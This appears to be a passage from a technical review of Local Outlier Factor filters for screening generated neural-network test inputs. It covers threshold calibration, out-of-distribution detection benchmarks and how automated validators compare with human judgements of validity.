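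The name "contamination" suits people who want to clean a data set and know roughly what share of it is bad. In novelty mode the reference data should already be clean, so the setting acts more like a tolerated rate of false rejections. scikit-learn's *Novelty detection with Local Outlier Factor (LOF)* fits a model with $k = 20$ to 200 points from two round clusters. It adds no outliers to these points but still sets contamination to 0.1, which puts about 20 of them beyond the cut-off. The scikit-learn developers suggest $k = 20$ in general and a higher value, such as 35, when more than 10% of the data are outliers, but a clean reference set gives no reason for the higher value.

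Training samples cannot replace calibration samples, because a training sample scored as new counts as its own neighbour. In scikit-learn, the example's ten training points all score 1.0 or less this way, whereas their correct scores reach 1.25. A developer who set the threshold at the highest of the incorrect scores would choose 1.0 and reject many ordinary inputs.

The attribute `negative_outlier_factor_` holds the correct training scores, but even these are not quite comparable with scores for new inputs, because each training sample has influenced the densities of its neighbours. Using separate calibration samples avoids both problems.

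Results can also depend on the version of scikit-learn. Until version 0.22, the default contamination was 0.1, so an old program that relied on the default may have used a different threshold than it would now. scikit-learn's *Version 1.9* (2026) lists new arithmetic for a power transform that some developers use to make skewed columns more symmetrical. The transformed values may differ slightly in edge cases, which would also change any LOF scores calculated from them.

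### Four threshold rules

The simplest rule is to use a fixed threshold, such as 1.5. This needs no calibration data, but it doesn't guarantee any particular error rate. The value 1.5 doesn't follow from the LOF formula, and the drop in density it represents depends on the number of dimensions. The same threshold could reject hardly any genuine inputs in one project and a large share of them in another.

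A quantile of held-out genuine inputs does control the rate of false rejections, here meaning rejections of genuine inputs. With $n$ calibration scores in increasing order, the threshold for a rate $\alpha$ is the score at position

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

With 999 calibration scores and $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold is the 950th smallest score. If a new genuine input is drawn independently from the same distribution as the calibration samples, its score has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold, because it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. This holds whatever the shape of the score distribution.

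The 5% is an average over possible calibration sets. With 999 scores, the rejection rate for a single set will usually be between about 4% and 6%. With 99 scores, it could easily be from 2% to 10%. The rate is also an average over all inputs. A filter that rejects 3% of the common classes and 43% of a rare class that makes up a twentieth of the data has an overall rate of 5%. Separate thresholds for each class would correct this if each class had enough calibration samples.

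Under the quantile rule, the filter may still reject more than 5% of valid generated inputs, because these can lie further from the training data than genuine inputs typically do. The rule also doesn't control how many invalid inputs the filter accepts, because the developer can set the threshold without looking at any invalid inputs.

Examples of anomalies can help with this. The validator DAIV, from Dola and colleagues, rejects inputs to which a generative model assigns a low density. It uses the threshold with the best F-measure on a mixture of genuine inputs and chosen anomalies. If $TP$ is the number of anomalies that the filter rejects, $FP$ the number of genuine inputs that it rejects and $FN$ the number of anomalies that it accepts, the F-measure is

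$$F = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

The threshold with the highest F-measure depends on the mix of anomalies and genuine inputs that the developer puts together. Suppose a strict threshold rejects 80% of the anomalies and 20% of the genuine inputs, while a lenient one rejects 60% and 5%. With 100 of each, the strict threshold has an F-measure of 0.80 and the lenient one 0.73. With 10 anomalies and 100 genuine inputs, the rejection rates are the same, but the strict threshold's F-measure drops to 0.42 and the lenient one's to 0.57, so the lenient threshold is now preferred.

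This rule finds the best compromise between the two error rates for the chosen anomalies, but it doesn't limit either rate. The threshold it selects also depends on the kind of anomaly. A threshold that separates digits from pictures of clothing may be far too lenient for digits with one misplaced stroke. People could label a sample of the generator's own output and use the invalid inputs as anomalies. These would be more relevant, but the labeling would have to be repeated for every new generator.

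SelfOracle, a monitor for self-driving cars, fits a Gamma distribution to the scores that it calculates on normal driving. Its scores are an autoencoder's reconstruction errors, but a developer could apply the same rule to LOF. For a target false-alarm rate $\varepsilon$, the threshold $\theta$ solves

$$\int_0^{\theta} \frac{s^{a-1}e^{-s/b}}{\Gamma(a)\,b^a}\,ds = 1 - \varepsilon$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the fitted shape and scale. If the calibration scores have a mean of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, matching these two numbers gives $a = 121$ and $b = 0.0091$. The threshold is then 1.27 for a rate of 5% and 1.51 for a rate of 0.01%.

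Fitting a Gamma curve is mainly useful because it lets a developer set a very low target rate with little data. The quantile rule needs at least 9,999 calibration inputs for a rate of 0.01%, whereas a few hundred are enough to fit a curve. But the fitted curve is reliable only if the scores follow a Gamma distribution far into the tail, where there may be no data. LOF scores often bunch together near 1, with a few much higher values. Some distributions with the same mean and standard deviation have as much as 5.6% of their scores above 1.51, which is 560 times the 0.01% target. For a target of 5%, the quantile rule is safer because it makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

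### How many accepted inputs are invalid

A low rate of false rejections is easy to mistake for a promise about the accepted inputs. Suppose that a generator produces 1,000 inputs, of which 300 are invalid by human judgement. The filter rejects 5% of the valid inputs and 60% of the invalid ones:

| | Valid | Invalid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Rejected | 35 | 180 | 215 |
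| Accepted | 665 | 120 | 785 |

Of the 785 accepted inputs, 120 are invalid, or 15%. The filter has halved the share of invalid inputs from 30%, but the accepted set is still well short of 95% valid. If $\pi$ is the share of generated inputs that are invalid, $r$ the rate of false rejections and $q$ the share of invalid inputs that the filter accepts, then the share of invalid inputs in the accepted set is

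$$\frac{\pi q}{\pi q + (1-\pi)(1-r)}$$

Here $\pi = 0.3$, $r = 0.05$ and $q = 0.4$. If the same filter followed a generator that produced only 10% invalid inputs, 4.5% of the accepted inputs would be invalid. If the generator produced 60% invalid inputs, 39% of the accepted inputs would be invalid. To make 95% of the accepted inputs valid in the original example, the filter would have to reject 88% of the invalid ones instead of 60%.

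The share of invalid inputs can be much higher among the failures that the generator reports, since invalid inputs often count as failures. Suppose that the generator reports 10% of the valid inputs and 80% of the invalid ones as failures, and that within each group the filter accepts failures and non-failures at the same rate. The accepted set then contains about 67 valid failures and 96 invalid ones, so 59% of the accepted failures are invalid, compared with 77% before filtering.

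Developers can estimate these shares by asking people to judge a random sample of the accepted inputs, or of the accepted failures. The sample has to be reasonably large. If 15 of 100 sampled inputs are invalid, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 23%.

### LOF filters in use

DeepConcolic shows how an LOF filter works inside a neural-network test generator. The search first proposes an input. DeepConcolic checks its distance from the record it started with, applies the LOF filter and then compares the network's predictions for the two. Besides the settings already given, the filter for the smartphone example used a cut-off of -1.5, which is also scikit-learn's default. The tutorial does not give a value for $k$. Berthier and colleagues ran the filter with two kinds of search:

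| What the search kept small | Starting records | Attempts | Accepted inputs | Misclassified | Feature coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of changed columns | 1 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 33% throughout |
| Number of changed columns | 100 | 1,000 | 111 | 0 | 40% to 89% |
| Largest change in any column | 100 | 100 | 74 | 0 | 40% throughout |

Feature coverage is the share of chosen ranges of the network's internal features that the tests reach. The three runs accepted 185 inputs in total, and the network classified all of them correctly. The LOF filter's contribution to this result is unknown, because the authors did not report how many inputs it rejected or repeat the runs without it. The limit on distance from the starting record may be the main reason for the result.

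Berthier and colleagues checked the accepted records by plotting the values of 32 of the 561 columns next to the training data. Nobody judged whether the records described possible movements. Such plots can reveal unusual values in a single column but not impossible combinations of ordinary values, and catching those combinations is a large part of the reason for using the filter. Berthier and colleagues expected specialists in sensor data to use more advanced checks.

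LOF has a similar role in counterfactual explanation, which looks for a small change to an input that would alter a model's decision, such as a change that would get a rejected loan application approved. *ACE* (Guerrero and Rojas, 2025) describes a program that searches for such changes with few queries to the model. The program discards any candidate whose LOF is 1.5 or higher by giving it an infinite penalty. The printed code uses scikit-learn in novelty mode with $k = 20$.

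ACE's choice of reference set is less reassuring, because the printed code appears to fit LOF to the points that ACE has gathered for its own approximation of the model, not to the full training set. ACE starts with 30 points in most of the experiments and 15 in the one on blood donors. It then adds each candidate that it submits to the model, ending with 54 to 78 points on average. The reference set therefore grows to include generated inputs, which can gradually change what the filter accepts. In the blood donor experiment, $k = 20$ also exceeds the number of starting points, so at first every point is a neighbour. The code also scales the columns when it measures distance from the original input but gives LOF the unscaled values.

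Guerrero and Rojas compared the plausibility of programs' explanations using an affinity score, $e^{1-\text{LOF}}$ capped at 1. On 100 randomly chosen cases from a diabetes data set, ACE averaged 0.98, Growing Spheres 0.74 and BayCon 0.27. This is weak evidence that ACE's explanations are more realistic, because ACE also uses LOF to select candidates, and an input exactly at the cut-off has an affinity of 0.61. Growing Spheres averaged 0.74 even though it has no LOF filter and only searches for the nearest change of label.

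One of the ACE examples turns a handwritten 8 into a digit that looks like a 9. This is a good counterfactual because a counterfactual is meant to show what would change the classifier's answer. A test generator that kept 8 as the expected answer would wrongly report a failure. An LOF filter fitted to all digits could accept the image for either use.

Other programs make plausibility part of the search. *Don't Explain Noise* (Forel, Parmentier and Vidal, 2022) cites 2020 work by Kanamori and colleagues that uses LOF this way, and lists it among methods based on integer programming. These methods express the permitted changes as mathematical constraints, and a solver finds the smallest change that satisfies them. Forel and colleagues define a plausible counterfactual as one that is not an outlier of the target class, the class the user wants the model to predict. A test generator with a separate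 LOF model for each class would normally compare the input with the class of its seed instead.

Forel and colleagues also checked whether counterfactuals still worked after they retrained a model on the same data with different random choices. They studied ensembles such as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. On most data sets, fewer than half of the ordinary counterfactuals still produced the desired label, and requiring plausibility did not solve the problem. If neural networks behave similarly, retraining alone may remove some of the failures that pass an LOF filter.

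## How well the score recognises out-of-distribution inputs

Premise 2 of the argument for filtering is that nearness to the training samples separates in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs. Researchers usually test this by mixing held-out genuine inputs with foreign ones. The most common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random foreign input as odder than a random genuine one, so guessing gives 50%. Another measure, closer to what a filter does, is the share of foreign inputs that pass when the threshold is set to let 95% of genuine inputs pass.

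How well the score recognises out-of-distribution inputs depends heavily on where they come from. They can be far from the training data, such as random noise or images from an unrelated collection, or near it, such as slightly distorted genuine inputs or blends that fall into a gap between training clusters. Most generators alter a genuine seed a little at a time, so they mostly produce near inputs.

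### Experiments with LOF on image data

Luan, Gu and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, built a monitor that checks the activations of one or more hidden layers with either LOF or an isolation forest. An isolation forest splits the data at random until each point is alone, and treats points that need few splits as outliers. They call LOF promising in precision, recall, F1, accuracy and speed during testing. Most of these figures change with the mix of genuine and foreign inputs, as the F-measure did earlier, so they may not hold for generated inputs. A scikit-learn example compares the same two methods on ordinary data sets, and the better method depends on the data.

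Szyc and colleagues compared LOF with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's activations $z$ lie from a class mean $\mu_c$ while allowing for how much the activations normally vary in each direction:

$$d_c(z)^2 = (z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c)$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, and the smallest distance to any class is the score. Szyc and colleagues used activations from several layers of two image classifiers. They tested ordinary LOF with Euclidean distance and a version with cosine distance and a separate model for each class, both with $k = 20$. In the table, the first figure is the AUROC and the second is the share of foreign inputs that pass when 95% of genuine inputs do:

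| Training data and network | Foreign inputs | Mahalanobis | LOF | Per-class LOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-101 | CIFAR-100 | 90.5%, 46% | 92.4%, 36% | 93.2%, 34% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-101 | House numbers | 99.5%, 1% | 99.9%, under 1% | 99.9%, under 1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | Unfamiliar ImageNet classes | 93.7%, 28% | 94.2%, 26% | 92.3%, 34% |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet-B3 | Unfamiliar ImageNet classes | 98.1%, 8% | 98.1%, 9% | 95.4%, 22% |

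CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, and CIFAR-100 contains similar photographs from other classes. All three scores recognise house numbers as out-of-distribution almost perfectly, but fail to flag about a third or more of the CIFAR-100 photographs. Per-class LOF is the best of the three on CIFAR-10 and the worst on ImageNet.

These figures somewhat overstate LOF's performance, because Szyc and colleagues used foreign samples to decide how much weight to give each layer. They also tried LOF on the last hidden layer alone, which needs no foreign samples. On the unfamiliar ImageNet classes, AUROC then fell to 88.4% for ResNet-101 and 89.2% for EfficientNet-B3, and the filter passed 44% and 31% of the foreign images, respectively. A developer who has no examples of bad inputs can expect results closer to these.

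LOF did worse against other rivals. Ouyang, Echizen and Seo (2023), in *A Novel Statistical Measure for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Data Quality Assurance*, trained autoencoders on three image collections and compared four established scores on the encoder's activations. All the foreign inputs were far cases:

| Training data | Foreign inputs | LOF | Nearest neighbours | Kernel density | Mahalanobis |
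|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Noise | 94.2% | 99.8% | 98.2% | 95.8% |
| MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 | 93.3% | 97.1% | 97.9% | 87.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 99.1% | 97.9% | 98.8% | 98.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST digits | 70.1% | 97.9% | 99.8% | 90.1% |
| Traffic signs | Noise | 74.9% | 60.5% | 70.2% | 71.3% |
| Traffic signs | MNIST digits | 95.9% | 97.3% | 71.8% | 97.9% |
| Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 | 78.7% | 86.2% | 62.6% | 62.4% |

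Nearest-neighbour distance has a higher AUROC than LOF in five of the seven rows, and kernel density does in three. Nearest-neighbour distance averages 91%, LOF 87% and kernel density 86%. Most of LOF's deficit against nearest-neighbour distance comes from one row, MNIST digits among CIFAR-10 photographs. Without that row, LOF averages 89.3% and nearest-neighbour distance 89.8%.

One possible reason for the 70.1% is that the digits landed in a sparse region of the photographs' activations. Widely spaced neighbours would then have made the digits' scores moderate, as happened to the point 7 among the ten training points. Ouyang and colleagues did not investigate this. Their printed formula also averages plain distances, without the floor that smooths LOF, and they do not report $k$.

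The two comparisons conflict less than they seem to. Szyc and colleagues did not test nearest-neighbour distance, and LOF also beats the Mahalanobis distance in four of Ouyang and colleagues' seven rows. The Mahalanobis distance was at a disadvantage there because it used one mean for the whole collection instead of one for each class. Nearest-neighbour distance also has an advantage on far out-of-distribution inputs, as it did on global anomalies in *ADBench*.

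### Distances in many dimensions

A network's hidden layers often have a thousand or more dimensions, where distances between points become very similar. For the same $m$ independent features with a standard deviation of 1, the squared distance between two genuine inputs averages $2m$. If each feature is normally distributed, the squared distance has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{8m}$. The distance itself is then about $\sqrt{2m}$, with a standard deviation of about 1 however large $m$ is. Distances are therefore about 4.5 ± 1 in 10 dimensions and 44.7 ± 1 in 1,000, so in 1,000 dimensions the nearest training sample is only slightly nearer than the farthest.

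If a typical input is moved a distance of 5 away from the rest, its squared distance from the others grows by 25 on average. The earlier formula for a single changed column, with $\delta = 5$, gives its approximate LOF.

Genuine inputs also differ in how far they lie from the rest. Their average squared distance from the others varies with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2m}$, and the increase of 25 has to stand out against this:

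| Dimensions | LOF after the move | Increase in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 1.06 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 1.006 | 0.6 |

The formula treats all training samples as equally close. This is crude in 10 dimensions but reasonable in 1,000, where the move is indistinguishable from the ordinary differences between genuine inputs.

Extra dimensions do no harm if they also help to distinguish out-of-distribution inputs. If every one of 1,000 features shifts by 0.5, the squared distances grow by 250, which is again 5.6 standard deviations. The LOF is still only about 1.06, although among evenly spread points in 1,000 dimensions, a distance ratio of 1.06 means that the true density falls by a factor of $1.06^{1000}$, or more than $10^{25}$. A threshold taken from held-out genuine inputs would catch most such inputs, while a fixed threshold of 1.5 would accept them all.

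Szyc and colleagues simulated the harder situation, in which the total shift stays the same as the number of dimensions grows. With 1,000 dimensions and 1,000 training points per class, the Mahalanobis distance did no better than guessing, while LOF kept an AUROC above 80%. A covariance matrix of that size has 500,500 different entries, and if each class has its own matrix, 1,000 points are too few to make it invertible. LOF needs no covariance matrix, but neither does plain nearest-neighbour distance. The simulation therefore supports using scores without a covariance matrix, but it is not evidence that dividing by the density of the neighbours helps.

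### What a learned representation keeps

A learned representation helps when it discards irrelevant variation, such as lighting, and keeps the differences that matter. The choice of representation can matter more than the choice of score. In *Text-ADBench*, Xiao and Fan (2025) tested anomaly detectors on embeddings from language models. The results depended mostly on the quality of the embeddings, and deep-learning detectors did no better than simple scores such as nearest-neighbour distance.

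*MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) describes neural collapse, a geometry that tends to appear in the last hidden layer of classifiers. Late in training, the activations of each class move towards the class mean, and the means become equally distant from one another. In a simplified version, every genuine input's activation lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of its class mean, and any two means are $K$ apart.

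This geometry is useful for detecting inputs in gaps. Suppose that an input lands halfway between two class means. Every training sample is then at least $K/2 - \varepsilon$ away, while samples of the same class are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart. If the classes are well separated and each has more than $k$ samples, the lower bound that Breunig and colleagues proved gives

$$\text{LOF} \ge \frac{K/2-\varepsilon}{2\varepsilon}$$

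which exceeds 1.5 once $K$ is more than $8\varepsilon$. The filter would reject the input.

The calculation only helps if the network places a meaningless blend in the gap between classes. Training rewards the network for separating the known classes but doesn't constrain where it places other inputs. A blend of two objects may well land inside one of the classes, where its LOF is close to 1.

Neural collapse can also make the filter reject valid inputs. If the training samples of a class are 0.1 apart, a valid new photograph that lands 0.3 away from them gets a LOF of about 3. Testing the filter on held-out genuine inputs would reveal this problem, while testing it on training samples would not. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that centre loss, a training penalty that pulls the activations of each class together, makes out-of-distribution detection worse.

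An autoencoder learns without labels, so its codes don't necessarily group images by what they show. In *Testing the Test*, Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) measured how often an image's nearest neighbours belong to a different class. For CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs, the share was 76% when they compared pixels and 79% when they compared the codes of a variational autoencoder, so compression did not bring images of the same class together. Random neighbours would give about 90%. For Fashion-MNIST, a collection of simple pictures of clothing, the shares were 24% and 23%.

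*Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods* (Diers and Pigorsch, 2022) fitted an isolation forest to only the network's confidence in each label. The method assumes that no label gets high confidence when an input is unlike the training data, so it misses out-of-distribution inputs that the network labels with its usual confidence.

### Near cases and recent benchmarks

OpenOOD is a widely used benchmark for detecting out-of-distribution inputs to image classifiers. Recent OpenOOD comparisons include nearest-neighbour distance as a baseline but often leave out LOF. The usual version of this baseline comes from *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022). It scales the activations of the last hidden layer to length 1 and measures the distance to the $k$-th nearest training sample.

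Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give its results for a ResNet-18 classifier. The second figure is again the share of foreign inputs that pass when 95% of genuine ones do:

| Training data | Near cases | Far cases |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.6%, 34% | 93.0%, 24% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.2%, 61% | 82.4%, 54% |
| ImageNet-200 | 81.6%, 60% | 93.2%, 27% |

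*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) still uses the same CIFAR figures as a baseline. In Järve and colleagues' comparison of near cases, nearest-neighbour distance had the highest AUROC for CIFAR-10, but other methods were slightly better for the two larger sets of classes. Kernel density did far worse on the same kind of activations, with AUROCs between 51% and 61%. It had done well on Ouyang and colleagues' digits, so its success seems to depend heavily on the representation.

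Newer methods do better than older ones on some far cases. Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, measured how much an input's activations must change before the network switches to another label. With CIFAR-100 as training data and four far collections, their best version averaged 97.1%, nearest-neighbour distance 82.9% and the Mahalanobis distance 68.5%. With CIFAR-10, their best average was 93.5%. The paper lists an average of 89.24% for nearest-neighbour distance, but the four results it gives average 93.1%. Kim and Yoon improved on the Mahalanobis distance by also using the variance of an input's distances to the different class means, and report the best results so far on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

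LOF is still used in other fields. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs* (2025) fits it in novelty mode to a network's embeddings, alongside nearest-neighbour distance, the Mahalanobis distance, an isolation forest and a one-class support vector machine. The study uses the best of the five on each data set as its baseline, which favours the group but does not show how well LOF itself performs.

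Ascárate and colleagues tested LOF on near out-of-distribution inputs. They removed one class at a time from an image collection, fitted LOF, nearest-neighbour distance and an isolation forest to the remaining classes, and checked whether the removed class looked unusual. An AUROC below 50% means that the removed class looked more ordinary than images from the remaining classes. Averaged over the three scores, this happened for 43% of the CIFAR-10 classes when the scores were computed on pixels and 50% when they were computed on autoencoder codes. The figures were the same for Imagenette, a collection of larger photographs, but only 3% and 23% for Fashion-MNIST.

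Ascárate and colleagues blame the test more than the scores. Photographs of a removed class can lie in the middle of the other classes, while some genuine photographs lie at the margins, so neither group is consistently more unusual. They also argue against reversing the score, because nobody knows in advance which kind of anomaly will come up. A developer who relies on a representation that places photographs this way has the same problem.

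Even these near cases differ from what most generators produce. A CIFAR-100 photograph shows a real object from the wrong set of classes, while a generator may return the right object with some pixels altered. None of these results show how often LOF detects slightly distorted inputs. Diers and Pigorsch cite work by Chen and colleagues in which most detectors did poorly on deliberately perturbed images.

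The filter is also likely to miss small changes that ruin an image. If a generator moves a seed by a distance $\delta$, its distance from any training sample changes by at most $\delta$. If genuine neighbours are typically 10 apart and $\delta$ is 1, the average distance from the seed's old neighbours grows by at most 10%, so the LOF would normally rise by no more than about that much. The filter will therefore accept nearly every such input if the seed was ordinary, which is the right decision only if the change is harmless.

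### Whether a sample has an edge

An LOF filter draws a boundary, but the training samples alone do not determine where the training distribution ends. Suppose that a certain situation makes up 0.1% of the distribution. The chance that a random sample of 3,000 inputs, the number in DeepConcolic's reference set, contains no example of it is

$$(1-0.001)^{3000} \approx 0.05$$

On average, the sample would contain three examples of this situation. With $k = 20$, most of a new example's neighbours would therefore come from other situations, and the filter might well reject it even though it is in distribution.

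High-dimensional data also leaves most of the space empty. Splitting each of the 561 columns of the smartphone data into a high and a low half gives $2^{561}$ combinations, or about $10^{169}$, and a sample of 3,000 records can occupy at most 3,000 of them. Unless the columns are strongly related, most new genuine records could therefore fall into combinations that no reference record has. To separate the plausible combinations from the implausible ones, a detector needs an assumption about which differences matter, and the choice of distance supplies it.

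According to *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026), nearest-neighbour methods accept inputs close to their reference points, while the Mahalanobis distance relies on a compact description of each class. Different detectors can therefore draw quite different boundaries around the same training samples.

Järve and colleagues point out that even the true density depends on the representation. Suppose that a measurement $x$ is evenly distributed between 0 and 1. Its density is the same everywhere, so no value is more unusual than another. If a program stores $y = x^2$ instead, the density of $y$ is

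$$p(y) = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{y}}$$

After the transformation, an input with $x = 0.9$ has a ninth of the density of one with $x = 0.1$, although the inputs themselves have not changed. LOF is less sensitive to such smooth stretching because it is a ratio of distances. But if a transformation closes a gap, LOF will also miss the inputs inside it.

Knowing the true density of the genuine inputs, $p_{\text{in}}(x)$, would still not be enough, because the best possible ranking orders inputs by the ratio $p_{\text{out}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x)$, where $p_{\text{out}}$ is the density of the foreign inputs. Järve and colleagues show that ranking by low $p_{\text{in}}$ alone is optimal if the foreign inputs are spread evenly over the space. A generator's inputs instead gather around its seeds and near the points where the network changes its answer, so many of its bad inputs may lie where $p_{\text{in}}$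 is high. Järve and colleagues also cite a proof by Fang and colleagues that no method can learn to detect every kind of foreign input perfectly from genuine data alone.

Genuine inputs can look unusual too. When Ouyang and colleagues ranked real traffic-sign photographs by their own score, the most unusual ones included dark, blurred and partly hidden signs. A strict filter might reject these photographs, which a tester would want to keep.

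A low LOF means only that, in the chosen representation, the input's surroundings are about as dense as those of its nearest training samples. It is some evidence that the input is in distribution if the filter has also rejected most out-of-distribution inputs of a similar kind in a test. High detection rates on images of noise or house numbers are little help to a developer whose generator makes small changes to digits.

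*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) warns that very good detection results can give a false impression of safety. It proposes judging runtime monitors by how well they discard wrong predictions. A filter for test inputs needs a different standard, because the tester is looking for valid inputs that the network gets wrong.

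## Whether accepted inputs are valid to people

Premise 3 of the argument for filtering is that in-distribution inputs are valid tests. To check it, researchers run generated inputs through a validator, ask people to judge the same inputs, and compare the results. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for an LOF filter on a neural-network test generator. The evidence comes from studies of other validators, one of which uses distances to the nearest training samples, and almost all of it concerns images.

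### How validators reach a verdict

DAIV and SelfOracle both train a variational autoencoder on the tested network's training data and reject a generated image if the autoencoder reconstructs it poorly. An autoencoder is best at reconstructing images similar to those it was trained on, so a large error suggests that the generated image differs from those images. SelfOracle's autoencoder returns one reconstructed image, while DAIV's returns a mean and a variance for every pixel, so DAIV's score also reflects how uncertain the reconstruction is.

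DeepSVDD trains a network $\varphi$ to place genuine inputs close to a single centre $c$, and scores a new input by its distance from that centre:

$$d(x) = \lVert \varphi(x) - c \rVert$$

It accepts inputs inside a sphere around $c$, whose usual radius leaves up to 10% of the training samples outside.

A multimodal language model instead takes the image and a written definition of validity, and classifies the image as valid or invalid. Because it doesn't measure distance to the training data, it can in principle detect that a picture made of familiar textures shows no object.

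### Five generators and 220 assessors

Riccio and Tonella ran the first study to compare several kinds of generator using both automated validators and people. They tested DeepXplore, DLFuzz, Sinvad, DeepJanus and Feature Perturbations, which alters the early layers of a generative model. Each generator produced 100 misclassified images for MNIST and 100 for SVHN, a collection of house numbers, all meant to show the digit 5. For ImageNet, each of the four applicable generators produced 20 images meant to show pizza. Two crowdworkers either labelled each image or said that it did not belong to the task. Riccio and Tonella used 220 assessors in total and discarded images whose two assessors disagreed about validity.

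On average, DAIV and SelfOracle accepted 84% of the inputs and agreed with people on 78%. The table gives averages over the generators. Its last column is the share of valid inputs that kept their original label:

| Data set | DAIV agrees with people | SelfOracle agrees with people | Accepting everything would agree | Labels kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 67% | 83% | 96% | 79% |
| SVHN | 70% | 76% | 81% | 38% |
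| ImageNet | 87% | 87% | 87% | 93% |

The 78% agreement is lower than a tester would have achieved by accepting every input. Most of the inputs were valid, so that tester would have agreed with the assessors 88% of the time, as the fourth column shows.

Across the three data sets, people judged 95 inputs invalid and 819 valid, so 10.4% were invalid before filtering. DAIV rejected 40 of the invalid inputs but also 216 of the valid ones. SelfOracle rejected 29 invalid inputs and 107 valid ones. Invalid inputs made up 8.4% of those DAIV accepted and 8.5% of those SelfOracle accepted.

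Most of the correct rejections involved the black-and-white outlines that DeepJanus made from house numbers. DAIV rejected all 76 of these outlines and SelfOracle all but one, although people could read 46 of them. Of the 65 invalid inputs from the other combinations of generator and data set, DAIV rejected ten and SelfOracle none.

Riccio and Tonella attribute the errors to what the autoencoders had learned. Faint noise in the black background of an MNIST digit produces a large reconstruction error even though the digit is legible. ImageNet photographs, by contrast, have such varied edges and textures that the autoencoders could rebuild almost anything, and both validators accepted all the ImageNet inputs, including Sinvad's meaningless patchworks. DAIV sets its threshold with example anomalies, but for ImageNet these were photographs of celebrities, and the autoencoder rebuilt many of them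 well too.

How well the validators did depends partly on the definition of validity. A developer who requires realism as well as a recognisable digit, as Weissl and colleagues do, might want to reject the 46 legible outlines because no camera would produce them. If those count as correct rejections, agreement on SVHN rises to 83% for DAIV and 89% for SelfOracle, compared with 68% for accepting every input. Filtering by distribution is much easier to defend under this stricter definition, at least for this generator.

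Label preservation is a problem under either definition. Both validators accepted all of Sinvad's house numbers, and people judged 90% of them valid, but only 9% of the valid ones still showed a 5. A tester who relied on the validators would have reported many realistic images as failures, although the network had classified most of them correctly.

### Nearest neighbours against human labels

DeepKNN, the nearest-neighbour score from the out-of-distribution benchmarks, is the method most similar to LOF that has been tested against human labels. Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Valid Test Input Generation with Distribution Awareness for Deep Neural Networks*, compared it with DAIV, DeepSVDD and PixelCNN++, a model that estimates an image's probability density. They applied DLFuzz, Sinvad and three versions of DeepXplore to 100 MNIST digits and 100 images from a driving data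 set, and four volunteers judged the results. For driving images, the volunteers judged whether the scene could occur in real driving, with the road clear enough to steer by.

DeepKNN used the 50th nearest training sample for digits and the 100th for driving images. Its threshold let 95% of genuine test images pass, which is the quantile rule described earlier. The study's counts give these error rates by human judgement:

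| | Digits | Driving images |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid inputs that DeepKNN rejected | 38 of 81 (47%) | 17 of 125 (14%) |
| Valid inputs that DeepKNN rejected | 95 of 419 (23%) | 30 of 375 (8%) |
| Agreement with people | 72% | 72% |
| Agreement from accepting everything | 84% | 75% |

Of the four validators, DeepKNN had the highest average agreement on digits. DeepSVDD had the highest on driving images, at 77%, the only average in the study that was higher than accepting every input would give.

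The threshold should reject about 5% of genuine images, but it rejected 23% of the valid generated digits. Filtering reduced the share of invalid digits from 16% to 12%, and the share of invalid driving images only from 25% to 24%.

Most of the missed driving images came from Sinvad. All 100 of its images were so blurred that people judged them invalid, and DeepKNN accepted 99. Blurring may leave the broad layout of a road scene intact, in which case the network's features would change little. PixelCNN++ rejected 75 of the blurred images, but it also rejected all 100 driving images to which DLFuzz had added noise, which people considered valid.

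### Learning from human verdicts

Since the statistical validators agreed poorly with people, a natural step is to train a validator on people's answers. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) did this in *DEEPNAQQAL* with images from the same five generators. They reused Riccio and Tonella's MNIST and SVHN images and labels, produced a larger ImageNet set of 480 images, and recruited another 96 assessors for that set.

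DeepNaqqal starts from VGG16, an image classifier already trained on ImageNet. The developers replace its last part with one that outputs "valid" or "invalid", and train only that part on the human labels. Invalid examples are scarce, so the program can add slightly cropped, rotated or recoloured copies of existing images. It keeps a copy only if the tested network still misclassifies it, because the validator is meant to judge reported failures. The experiments used 70% of the images for training and 30% for testing, and the results were averaged over seven runs.

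The six rivals were DAIV, SelfOracle, DeepSVDD and three multimodal models. None of them uses LOF or nearest neighbours. Their agreement with people was:

| Validator | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNaqqal | 98.0% | 85.9% | 96.1% |
| DAIV | 67.7% | 70.1% | 94.7% |
| SelfOracle | 83.4% | 75.9% | 93.9% |
| DeepSVDD | 82.6% | 79.2% | 68.4% |
| LLaVA | 66.7% | 61.0% | 86.7% |
| GPT-4o | 77.7% | 68.2% | 89.6% |
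| GPT-5.1 | 78.2% | 75.2% | 92.2% |

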